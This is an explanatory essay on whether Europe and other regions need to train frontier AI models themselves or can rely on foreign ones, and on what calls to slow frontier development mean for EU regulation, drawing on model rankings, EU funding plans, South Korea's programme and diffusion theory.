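# Whether regions need to build frontier AI, and what calls to slow its development mean for regulation

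## Frontier AI, the regions that do not build it, and the two disputes

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies build the leading models, Chinese companies are some distance behind, and the rest of the world mostly uses what those companies release. The European Union, which is in the last group, wants frontier developers of its own but has few. It also has the most detailed law on such models, the AI Act.

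Policymakers in regions that do not build frontier AI face two disputes. The first is over whether a region has to train frontier models itself to share in their benefits, or can do as well by using models from elsewhere. The second is over what a slowdown in frontier development would mean for the legal duties that already bind developers. It dates from 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies and the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, called for slower development.

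### The terms

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. The same model can draft letters, write code and summarise contracts, whereas a model trained only to read X-rays does one job. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, one of the cheaper models in Google's current family, is a general-purpose model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Because this status depends on how a model compares with others, a model can lose it within months without changing. Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, is a frontier model in late 2026.

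Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone with suitable computers can download, run and alter it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an example. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and charges for access by the token, a fragment of a word. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup that takes its dates and prices from the developers' own pages, lists eight models, all closed, that Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI released between 9 and 18 November. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2; Alibaba charges $1.50 and $4.50 for Qwen4-Max.

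Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to a more strictly regulated class, models with systemic risk. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach that threshold, while ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about twelve days. Training compute is only a rough guide to a model's capability.

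### Who builds at the frontier

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs the same nine tests on models from different developers and combines the results into an index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In the 27 October 2026 edition, 60% of the index came from private questions or answers that developers have not seen, which makes it harder to train a model for the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google came next with 50.

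The best open-weight entry, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46. Moonshot had not yet released its weights at that date. Artificial Analysis put the open-weight gap at 12 points, up from 3. It added or revised five of the nine tests in that edition, so the test changes may explain part of the widening.

The other common method is to ask users. On the platform Arena, people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and their votes produce a ranking. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese technology site, reported that American developers held all top ten places in the overall list for the last week of November. Google took the first three, and the best Chinese model came 22nd. These votes measure preference, and many of the gaps are within the margin of error. China's lag also varies by task, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came ninth in the separate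 list for building web pages. Both methods put the United States ahead, though they disagree about which American company leads.

No European model appears in the leading group of either ranking. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral AI, a Paris company that trains its own general-purpose models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told EU leaders in November that Europe already had the technology and talent to take the lead but lacked speed, money and coordination, according to his staff's account in Boursorama (2026). He was asking for investment from which his own company could expect to benefit. Roberta Metsola, President of the European Parliament, said that she hated "the mantra that Europe has somehow lost the AI race" and pointed to the region's researchers, technology companies and industrial expertise, according to Yeni Şafak's *European leaders gather for informal meeting on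 AI, Ukraine*. However, a region can have all of these for a long time without producing a frontier model. The European Council's own preparatory note listed advanced models among the things for which the EU depends on foreign suppliers, along with computing power, semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and AI software, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026).

### What "building" covers

That list shows that "building" AI can refer to several different activities. A politician who wants Europe to build AI may mean making chips, owning data centres, training a model from scratch, adapting an open-weight model, or building products on a rented one. These activities need different things, and a region can do some without the others.

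Even chipmaking involves separate trades, and Europe is not strong in all of them. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that manufacturers use to produce chips, but Europe depends on foreign suppliers for the finished semiconductors. Chip design is another trade. In December, European leaders backed a proposal to create a design company, with money from industry, that would pool orders from makers of cars, aircraft, weapons and robots. InfoCom's *Κοινή διακήρυξη οκτώ ευρωπαϊκών εταιρειών για τη βιομηχανική AI* (2026) gives 2028 as the target for the company's first designs.

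A data centre houses the chips and supplies them with power and cooling. Its owner needs capital, land and electricity, and can rent out the machines without training a model. According to von der Leyen in Report's *Costa* (2026), the EU has 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers. France has larger plans. In a post of 1 December, reproduced in enikos.gr's *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron wrote that France had reserved 25 gigawatts of electrical capacity for data-centre projects, compared with 0.9 gigawatts installed at the end of 2025.

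To train a model from scratch, a developer starts with parameters that encode nothing and adjusts them using a vast quantity of data. This takes skilled researchers and a great many chips working together, but the chips can be foreign and the data centre can belong to someone else. The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory that seven EU countries launched in December, is designed to separate the research from the ownership of the computers. Governments would lend time on public machines, while the laboratory would hire the researchers and choose the projects. AMD, an American chip company, is a founding partner. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the laboratory is to work on models of the physical world, simulation and tools for science. It could achieve all of these aims without producing a rival to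 Claude or GPT.

Adapting an open-weight model is far cheaper than training one from scratch. A firm downloads the weights and continues the training on its own data, such as maintenance records, using a small fraction of the original compute. It needs computers, some expertise and a good model that somebody else has trained and published. The open-weight models that Artificial Analysis lists at the top all come from Chinese developers. A European firm that adapts one of them is therefore building on a Chinese company's work, although it can run its copy on its own machines.

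Renting a model requires the least of a firm, which sends text to the developer's servers, pays by the token, and builds its product around the answers. AI can be widely used in a region that has no frontier developer. In 2025, 37% of EU businesses used AI, and 66% did in Finland, according to figures from von der Leyen in The Brussels Times. These figures do not show how much the businesses gained or whose models they used.

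European leaders do not agree on how many of these layers the region needs. António Costa, President of the European Council, said in a speech that he wants the EU to be a leading player across the whole "AI value chain", from research to deployment (The Brussels Times, *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns*). In Paris, von der Leyen took the narrower position that Europe should concentrate its investment "where the risks of dependency are the greatest" (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). Her test could favour chips or computing capacity over models, or the reverse, depending on which supplier looks least reliable.

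### Why the disputes meet in Europe

Macron stated the ambition to build most plainly in his post of 1 December, which said that Europeans want to create, finance, produce and deploy their own innovations, not merely consume other people's. But a company can be a consumer at one layer and a producer at another. A carmaker that designs better cars with a rented American model consumes the model and produces the cars. Whether its region loses much depends largely on how the gains are divided between the model's users and its owners, and on whether the owners keep supplying it. Von der Leyen raised the supply risk in Paris, where she said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. If access is not secure, wider use of foreign models leaves a region more exposed to losing them. If it is secure, the case for training models at home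 has to rest on profits, skills and control.

The other dispute is over slowing frontier development. A company that delays its next model still has earlier models on the market, and the AI Act's duties on providers, the companies that develop models and put them on the market, apply regardless of when the next one is released. Slower development and lighter regulation are separate demands, often made by different people, though they are easy to confuse because both are often discussed as ways to reduce pressure. The eight European companies behind the Paris projects have asked for simpler EU rules on AI while they try to speed up. Many scientists want internationally coordinated regulation, as The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* noted.

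In Europe, the answer to one dispute affects the other. The two could stay separate in a region with many frontier developers, or in one with no law on their models. Slower frontier development might give Mistral time to catch up, or it might keep the current leaders ahead. Lighter legal duties might help a new European developer, but the American leaders would benefit too. Because the EU hosts so few frontier developers, it has to apply its law mostly to companies whose staff and computers are abroad.

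### From August 2025 to December 2026

The events that brought the two disputes together fall within sixteen months.

- August 2025: the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models begin to apply.
- August 2026: the European Commission gains the power to enforce them.
- September 2026: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, publishes an essay calling for a slower pace at the frontier. Large American technology companies sign a voluntary, non-binding code of conduct.
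- 14 October 2026: the date that the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *International AI Summit* page gives for a conference in Dublin to open a "European AI Innovation Month".
- 3 November 2026: Costa (2026), in *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*, invites the leaders of the 27 member states to discuss AI.
- 13 November 2026: the leaders meet in Dublin.
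- 17 November 2026: the innovation month closes in Brussels, where the Commission holds its Apply AI Summit.
- 2 December 2026: European leaders and eight companies meet in Paris.

The Dublin meeting was the first that EU leaders had devoted to AI. Costa's letter, quoted at length in dnoticias.pt's *Líderes reúnem-se na próxima semana em Dublin para debater Inteligência Artificial* (2026), set aside the morning for two outside guests. Mensch was to discuss Europe's competitiveness and sovereignty with the leaders, including critical dependencies, infrastructure powered by clean and affordable energy, large-scale investment, and wider adoption across the economy. The other guest was Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". His session covered fundamental rights and the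 protection of children, democratic processes, market concentration, cybersecurity, and what Europe could contribute to international cooperation on the safety of advanced AI. Over lunch the leaders were to discuss next steps. Stanciuc (2026) judges in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* that the agenda put competitiveness first.

The leaders took no major decision, as expected. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, said afterwards that the purpose had been to establish positions of principle, according to Calea Europeană's *Nicușor Dan, după primul summit în care liderii UE au discutat*. He said the difficulty was regulating for safety without holding Europe back in what promises to be an intense economic contest. He added that somebody must still answer for an accident when several AI systems act in a chain and no human checks each step. Estonia and Finland asked for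 a common EU mechanism to respond to serious AI incidents. Costa argued that the Union's experience with the AI Act equips it to help shape international standards in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Von der Leyen called for faster use of AI and promised a proposal on financing. Her call in Dublin is consistent with her earlier call to slow frontier development, since firms can adopt existing models quickly while developers advance the next ones slowly.

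The leaders agreed to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen, a castle in eastern Belgium. AI's effect on employment will be discussed later that year at a separate Social Summit, which employers and trade unions will attend.

The tone in Paris was more urgent. Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, chaired the meeting, and Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026) lists the eight companies as Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Macron said that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and could win the race. The companies' joint declaration gave few details and no funding sums. The French presidency estimated that the projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035, but did not explain how it reached that figure. The projects it described included chip design centres, a new generation of low-emission aircraft,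 and AI models for designing and testing vehicles. The one closest to the frontier was a plan by Mistral and ASML for European computing capacity to run advanced models.

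## The case for building frontier models in the region, and its cost

Most of the projects that the eight companies presented in Paris would use AI in European industry. Training frontier models in Europe is a different aim, and people want it for several reasons. Some of those reasons apply only if the European model is as good as the best in the world, while others would still apply to a model some way behind, which costs far less to make.

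### Security of supply

The fullest statement of the case comes from two researchers at Germany's Helmholtz Association, which runs large public research centres. Cyron and Jitsev, in *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models*, accept that Europeans should use open-weight models from the United States and China, but deny that this is enough. Their argument from supply runs as follows:

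1. By the 2030s, frontier models will run deep in Europe's economy and public administration.
2. With every new model, the developer can decide to keep the weights private, or politicians can forbid their release. Both have happened recently, though only for a time.
3. Nobody has yet shown that an older open-weight model can match the next generation after further training.
4. Therefore a Europe that cannot build frontier models could lose the most advanced capabilities in every field at once, and would find the loss nearly impossible to make good.

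The third premise is plausible, but it implies only that an old foreign model is a poor substitute for a new one, not that a European model would be a better substitute. A region that loses access to new foreign models can still run every open-weight model it has already downloaded, because nobody can withdraw those copies. A European model therefore adds security only if it is better than the best of them, or if its makers can keep improving it after the downloads stop. The second reason is stronger because it does not require Europe to be ahead today.

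European developers would still depend on the United States for the chips they train on for years to come, which complicates the argument for building models in the region. But a ban on chip sales would take longer to hurt them than a loss of model access, because chips they already own would keep working, while a rented model can be cut off the same day.

### The profit from AI

Macron's objection to Europeans merely consuming other people's innovations is partly about money. In the same post, which enikos.gr reproduced, he wrote that Europe must use its own savings to finance its own innovation. The argument is that much of the value AI creates will go to the owners of the models, who are mostly foreign, so it will leave Europe unless Europeans own some models too.

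Grimm's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* opposes a European effort to catch up. In a comment beneath the essay, a supporter of European technological sovereignty argued that Europe should build models quickly, "even if we remain steps behind the frontier", because foreign owners will otherwise "extract the rent". Rent here means income above what a supplier needs to stay in business. The usual reply is that competition between model developers will keep rent low, but the commenter called that "A BIG IF".

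If several developers sell models of similar quality, prices fall towards the cost of running them, and users keep most of the gain. If customers will pay much more for the best model, its owner can keep a large share of the gain. Prices in November 2026 fit the second case better. Claude Fable 5.2 cost about five times as much as Qwen4-Max per input token and nearly nine times as much per output token, though part of the difference may reflect higher running costs.

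Grimm agrees that customers will pay a premium for the best model but draws the opposite conclusion. In litigation, financial trading or competition between firms, a slightly better tool can bring a far larger payoff, so buyers go to the leader and "the second mover earns nothing". That is an exaggeration, since Mistral expects revenue of at least €1 billion by the end of 2026 and is valued at €21 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China*. But the revenue Mistral reported earlier in the year was less than one percent of Anthropic's, by Grimm's comparison. A European model would have to be nearly as good as the leading models to earn much of the profit that its supporters fear losing.

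Governments could instead support European AI companies by buying from them. Trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) reported that Macron wrote after the Dublin meeting that if Europeans want their companies to grow at home, they should give them their first large contracts there. Grimm objects that "buy European" rules could mean buying worse models with more security flaws. A public contract can help a young company improve, but if the product stays inferior, the contract only moves money from European taxpayers to European shareholders.

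### What only builders can learn

Cyron and Jitsev also argue that the region should build frontier models because the public needs to understand them. How a model behaves depends largely on its training data and its developer's methods. Outsiders can learn very little about either from the finished weights, and they cannot get a complete account of how today's leading models were made. If governments have a duty to assess these models thoroughly, they need people with detailed knowledge on their side, and Cyron and Jitsev think only people who have built at least some frontier models can have that knowledge.

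Their other scientific argument concerns the training pipeline, the steps from collecting data to making the last adjustments to the model. How these steps produce a capable model is a question for basic research. Scientists can study it only if they can inspect and repeat the steps, which the frontier companies do not let them do. They could do both with a publicly funded pipeline.

Neither argument requires a model that customers would choose over Claude or GPT. Researchers could learn a lot from an open model well behind the frontier by changing its training data and observing the result, although they would miss any behaviour that appears only at the largest scale. Regulators can also learn about models by demanding documents from developers under the AI Act. Cyron and Jitsev work in the kind of laboratory that a public programme would fund, but they are right that no open frontier pipeline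 exists.

A related argument is that engineers cannot learn to train large models by practising on small ones, because a large model requires keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research in South Korea, made a similar point about performance. He said his laboratory had to make its model much larger because small models alone would not close the gap with the big foreign companies (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*).

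Von der Leyen's case rests on pooling resources. When she announced public support for very large computing sites in February 2025, she compared them to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund together. The sites would let all of Europe's scientists and companies, "not only the biggest", develop very large models, according to Forsal's *W Unii powstaną cztery gigafabryki AI. Jest zapowiedź KE*. She wanted developers to compete on their capacity to innovate rather than on their access to chips or money, as Infostart's *Brutális pénzeket pumpál MI-fejlesztésbe az unió* (2025) quoted her. The comparison fits the research arguments well but the commercial ones badly, because CERN does not have to sell its results against rivals that outspend it every year.

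### A lead that may grow by itself

The most urgent argument for building frontier models in the region is that AI can speed up AI development. A frontier developer can use its best model internally to write code and run experiments before anyone else has it, which helps it produce the next model sooner. Revenue from the model also pays for more chips. If both effects are strong, the leaders pull further ahead with each generation, and every year of delay makes entry harder.

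Grimm thinks this describes the industry today and cites Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which has fallen further behind Anthropic and OpenAI over the past year. Google is not short of chips or money, so the example is some evidence for Grimm's view. But it is a single case, and a laboratory can fall behind because of its own mistakes.

The premises used to argue for building can also show that it is already too late. If a lead compounds, a region that starts far behind will fall further behind even while it spends heavily. If it does not, Europe can enter later at lower cost, and the urgency disappears. The argument favours a European effort now only if the gap is growing and money can still close it. Neither side has shown when both conditions hold. As a sign that a lead may not compound, Grimm notes that Google sells millions of chips to Anthropic instead of giving them all to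 its own laboratory, which would be an odd choice for a company that expected the leader to dominate the market.

### The plans and the money behind them

In Dublin, von der Leyen said Europe needs to invest at least €500 billion in AI. Costa told the same press conference that Europe must mobilise public and private money to develop its own competitive models, according to Yeni Şafak's *AB'nin yapay zeka için en az 500 milyar avroya ihtiyacı var*. Von der Leyen said the need is greatest in highly advanced models, chips and other hardware, according to News' *EU needs AI investments worth €500bn, von der Leyen says* (2026). The money is supposed to come from private investors and the next long-term EU budget. Le Monde reported that the estimate covers "the coming years" and that Europe has not secured most of the money, according to Arab48's *قمة أوروبية تبحث تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واستثمارات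 بـ500 مليار يورو* (2026).

The most concrete plan is for up to seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large data centres, or linked groups of them, where companies, universities and public bodies could train and run models. The original plan, from February 2025, had four sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, roughly four times as many as the AI factories then under construction. The Commission opened bidding on 30 July 2026. It offered up to €10 billion of EU and national money and hoped to attract at least €20 billion from private investors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that the original plan had €20 billion of public money, so the average public contribution per site would fall from €5 billion to about €1.4 billion if all seven are built.

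Under the terms of the tender, the EU can give up to €500 million to each of four medium-sized sites and up to €1 billion to each of three large ones. That makes up to €5 billion, which the participating countries are to match, bringing the total to that €10 billion. In the first phase, the EU would pay only a fifth of its share, or €1 billion in all, with €100 million for each medium-sized site and €200 million for each large one. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) also puts the money committed at about €1 billion, a thirtieth of the headline figure.

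In return, EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, and 18 member states would get computing time at the sites. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, each medium-sized site must start with at least as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful AI factory has now, and triple its capacity in the second phase. The three large sites must eventually reach at least four times that AI factory's level. If the 2025 ratio between gigafactories and AI factories still holds, only these three would match the size the Commission first announced for every gigafactory.

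Nobody had submitted a bid for the AI gigafactories by late October. The Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, as Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported, and then extended it to 4 February 2027 for the medium-sized sites. It later extended the deadline for the large sites again, to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Commission had at one stage hoped to choose the winners by the end of 2025.

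Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, called the delay "very regrettable". She said member states had asked for time to arrange finance and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). She had expected four or five initial proposals, and 77 arrived, for 60 locations, but these did not commit anyone to pay. Stanciuc attributes the delay to a dispute between member states over how much the EU budget for 2028–2034 should spend on competitiveness. The Czech bidder České Radiokomunikace complained that another unexpected delay looked unprofessional and that Europe needed investment rather than more paperwork.

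The private share of the funding is also at risk. Grimm and a colleague interviewed European data-centre operators, who all said that nobody would build at scale in Europe without subsidies, partly because of high power prices. Grimm adds that American companies hesitate to put their largest sites there because they fear new taxes, fines and changes to copyright rules. A completed gigafactory would still run mainly on American hardware. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give the winning bidders access to chips.

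Much less money goes directly to building models than to computing capacity. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reports that, under one programme, the Commission chose the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, to develop an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages. The Commission calls this a frontier model, but a parameter count measures a model's size and is only weak evidence of its ability.

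EFAI, the research laboratory that seven countries launched in Paris, has more than €1 billion in announced resources for its first phase. Private partners promised €800 million of this over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help, according to Libnanews. The governments are considering adding 100 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 AI chips running continuously. That would be a serious research resource if enough of the chips were in one place, but it would be much less useful for training a single large model if they were spread over many sites.

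Another plan is the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which would buy shares in European technology companies. The Commission proposed a legal basis for it on 25 November and wants it to operate from the start of the 2028–2034 budget, according to TelecomTV's *EC preps €50bn sovereign tech equity fund*. Virkkunen told reporters the fund would start at about €50 billion. The proposal doesn't include that figure or set aside any money, as CryptoPotato's *EU Targets €50B Fund for AI and Quantum* noted. Parliament and the member states have yet to consider the proposal.

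The Commission hopes to attract up to six euros of private investment for each public euro, according to a Financial Times report cited in UNN's *The EU plans to create a €50 billion fund*. If the €50 billion includes the private money, the public share could be as little as €7 billion. The fund would also invest in quantum computing and other fields, so AI developers would get only part of it. An independent manager would choose the companies, to keep politics out of the decisions. The Jacques Delors Centre, a research institute in Berlin, thinks such funds can fill gaps in European finance but may also distort the venture capital market, according to Mediafax's *Europa versus SUA și China. Planul de 50 de miliarde de euro*.

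The Paris projects are at an even earlier stage. Macron said the companies had not yet fixed timetables or budgets. ASML and Mistral's computing project would be a large European cloud provider with enough capacity to develop state-of-the-art AI models, according to a declaration by the companies and six national leaders that CursDeGuvernare published. The two companies still have to settle how to share the costs and find customers who will commit to using the capacity, according to Libnanews' *IA industrielle : huit groupes européens veulent concevoir leurs propres puces*.

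The eight companies together spend almost €40 billion a year on research and development, according to Antena 3's *Emmanuel Macron anunţă o alianţă a opt giganţi industriali europeni*. But most of them make aircraft, cars, telecoms equipment or business software, and only Mistral's main business is frontier models. Another 80 companies brought about 30 projects to Paris worth just over €3 billion in total, or about €100 million per project, Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported.

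### European plans beside American spending

Large American technology companies plan to spend more than $600 billion on data centres in 2026, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*. That is about 18 times the gigafactories' €30 billion, which is about $33 billion at the exchange rate that A News used in November. The annual gap is even wider, because the European sum covers several years.

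The table below converts the plans' totals to yearly amounts. The periods are assumed to be three years for the gigafactories, since construction is due to begin in 2027, and seven years for the two larger sums, to match the next EU budget. The sums overlap, so adding them would count some money twice.

| Plan | Total | Assumed period | Per year | US data-centre spending in 2026 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
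| Gigafactories | €30bn ($33bn) | 3 years | $11bn | 54 |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | €50bn ($55bn) | 7 years | $8bn | 76 |
| Von der Leyen's estimate of the need | €500bn ($551bn) | 7 years | $79bn | 8 |

Even if Europe raised the full €500 billion, it would spend less over seven years than the American companies plan to spend in one. Europe also starts with about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with about 75% for the United States, according to a Deutsche Welle report cited in UA.News' *Dublin Declaration on sovereign AI in the EU presented*. The investment company Atomico calculated that private investment in AI in the United States in the first nine months of 2026 was five times Europe's total over a decade. That is an annual rate nearly 70 times Europe's average, although a ten-year average understates what Europeans invest now.

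These ratios overstate the capacity Europe would need to build one or two competitive models. American companies rent out many of their machines and use others to answer requests from customers around the world, including Europeans. Training one model takes only part of that capacity.

Heavy spending does not guarantee a leading model. By Grimm's figures, Meta will spend $125 billion on chips this year, almost four times the whole gigafactory budget. It has also offered researchers more than $100 million each and is still failing to catch up. Supporters of a European programme therefore have to explain why it would do better with less. Pooled computing time and an open research culture might help, but they do not obviously make up for a shortage of people who have trained frontier models.

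### How far behind European models are

Mistral is the only European company that comes close to the leading AI laboratories, according to the Deutsche Welle report, but test scores suggest that it is still far behind. South Korea's science ministry compared models on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026. Claude Opus 5, then the best model in the world, scored 63 points. Four new Korean models each scored at least 31 and beat the main European and Canadian models, according to 이's *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. That puts Europe's best model, presumably one of Mistral's, roughly 32 points or more behind Claude Opus 5.

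These figures come from the ministry, which had an interest in making its own programme look good. They also use the August version of the index, so they are not directly comparable with the 58 points Claude Opus 5.5 scored in October. Even so, changes in the tests could not account for a gap this large.

The scores are relevant to the argument that a region needs its own models for security of supply. The best Korean model, with 47 points, ranked sixth in the world among open-weight models. A European company cut off from the closed American models in August could therefore have downloaded at least six open-weight models that scored well above anything made in Europe. A model at the level of Europe's best would serve research and preserve skills, but a company that needed an emergency replacement for Claude or GPT would have had better options.

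### South Korea's programme

South Korea is a useful comparison because its government has funded an attempt to build competitive models since late 2025 and publishes results. It supports several teams at once, tests their models every few months and drops the weakest. Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister of science, defends the programme on grounds of national security and economic sovereignty and says export controls on AI are becoming a reality, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*.

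The programme began with five teams. The government had planned to keep four, but in January 2026 it kept only three: LG AI Research, the telecoms company SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. Some candidates had been accused of relying too heavily on foreign technology, and the government dropped Naver Cloud, part of one of the country's best-known internet companies, for this reason. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reported that none of the eliminated teams wanted the second chance the government offered, and that people in the industry wondered whether the programme was losing momentum.

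By the next round, in August, another start-up, Motif Technologies, had filled the fourth place. The judges gave up to 40 points for test results, 35 for experts' opinions and 25 for users' opinions. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage went through again. Lee (2026) noted in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that Motif was eliminated despite its strong showing in international tests.

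The ministry's main claim of progress is that the best Korean model has moved closer to the best in the world. In January the best Korean model scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 51, a gap of 19 points. In August the scores were 47 and 63, a gap of 16. However, the model that scored 47 was Motif's, and Motif is no longer in the programme.

The detailed results allow an estimate of the other three teams' scores on the index, which counted for 25 of the judges' points. Motif received 11.9 of those points and the four teams averaged 9.48, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*. Motif's 11.9 out of 25 equals 47.6 out of 100, which matches its published score, so the judges seem to have simply scaled the index down. The other three teams averaged 8.67 points, which on that basis is about 35 out of 100, or about 28 points behind Claude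 Opus 5.

The choice is defensible given the programme's goals, which include producing models that Korean companies and public bodies will use. The experts liked Upstage's work with the web portal Daum and with a Korean chip designer, and SK Telecom's model is already in large commercial services. But because the programme rewards use as well as capability, it is not aiming only at the frontier. Its headline figure also makes the teams it still funds look better than they are.

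The state supplied only 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of 2026, rising to about 1,000 in the second half, while the EU originally planned 100,000 chips for a single gigafactory. The comparison is not exact, because LG and SK Telecom belong to large industrial groups and can add their own resources. Even so, a start-up in the programme reached three-quarters of the leader's score on the August index. Reaching that score seems to cost a small fraction of what the American companies spend, and closing the remaining gap may take nearly all the rest of that spending.

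This changes how much a region would have to spend to get each benefit of building. A programme on the Korean scale may be enough to create a public research pipeline or give engineers experience training large models, but not to win a share of the profits at the frontier if Grimm is right that customers concentrate on the best model.

### Public money and a model that soon goes out of date

Critics of public programmes object that a government would pay for something that quickly loses its value, and the Korean scores support them. Motif's model scored 47 points in August, below the 51 that GPT-5.2 had in January, so the best Korean model was at least seven months behind on the ministry's own comparison. By August the leading score had risen by another 12 points, so a government that buys one model and stops will own an outdated one within a year.

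Grimm also cites Quaero, which France and Germany set out to build in 2005 as a European rival to Google. The two governments disagreed, and Germany split off its own project, Theseus. Both projects had ended by 2013, and neither produced a competitor to Google's search engine.

The reply is that a government pays mainly for the know-how gained from building a model, rather than for the model itself. Lim conceded that LG's gains since the first round might look modest, but described the larger model as a technical trial its laboratory had to go through, and said the laboratory would use the know-how in the next one. SK Telecom's results give this some support. Its new model has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion, and scored 32.2 percentage points higher on average across 14 tests. The company's staff could build a better second model partly because they had already built the first.

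This reply holds only if the engineers stay and have another large model to train, because the know-how stays with them. Korea's knockout format puts some of that know-how at risk, since each round removes a team that has just learned how to do the work. Companies can carry on without state support, though, as Naver may. If the purpose is to keep a skilled team in practice, the government also has to pay for a new model every year or so, with more chips each time, for as long as the frontier keeps moving. The Korean ministry seems to have accepted this. In August it said that its existing methods would not be enough for a top-tier model, and that it was already discussing a new system of support with other ministries.

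## The case for using frontier AI without building it

A region that wants to build frontier AI has to pay for a new model every year or so. It could instead leave that expense to American and Chinese companies and spend its money helping firms, hospitals and public offices use the models those companies sell. People who recommend this for Europe think a country gains from a new technology mainly by using it widely, and they base much of their case on economic history.

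### Diffusion theory

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, made the fullest version of the argument in a 2024 book on technology and the rise of great powers. The book is about general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computing, which almost every industry can use. The older explanation of how they shift power between countries, leading-sector theory, is that the country that is first in a few new industries earns exceptional profits from them and pulls ahead. Ding argues instead, according to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), that long-run growth comes from diffusion, the spread of a technology across many sectors of the economy, and that this decides which nations rise.

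Ding credits Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution to the spread of iron machinery through many trades, more than to its cotton mills. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and standard parts across its factories. In the 1980s Japan excelled in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and many Americans feared that it would overtake them. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because its employers put computers to work throughout the economy. They could do so because the country had a broad supply of software engineers and computer scientists.

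These cases show that a lead in invention is not enough, but not that a country can do without one, because the winners were major producers too. American companies designed the microprocessors and wrote much of the software that American offices used. Ding also wants to know which great power will be strongest, whereas most Europeans want to know whether they will be better off. Europe could grow richer by using American models and still fall further behind the United States, which also uses them and collects the fees. A factory owned the steam engine it bought, but a firm that rents a model pays for every use and relies on the supplier to keep it available.

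### The argument applied to Europe

*The smart second mover*, an essay Saa-Requejo co-wrote, calls a European attempt to build frontier AI a costly mistake. Europe has a huge market, an educated workforce and strong industries in machinery, medicines and cars, all of which could gain from AI that others have invented. The essay compares Europe with the United States and Germany in the nineteenth century, which were large enough to exploit British inventions. The comparison is slightly awkward, since both countries soon became leading builders of machinery themselves.

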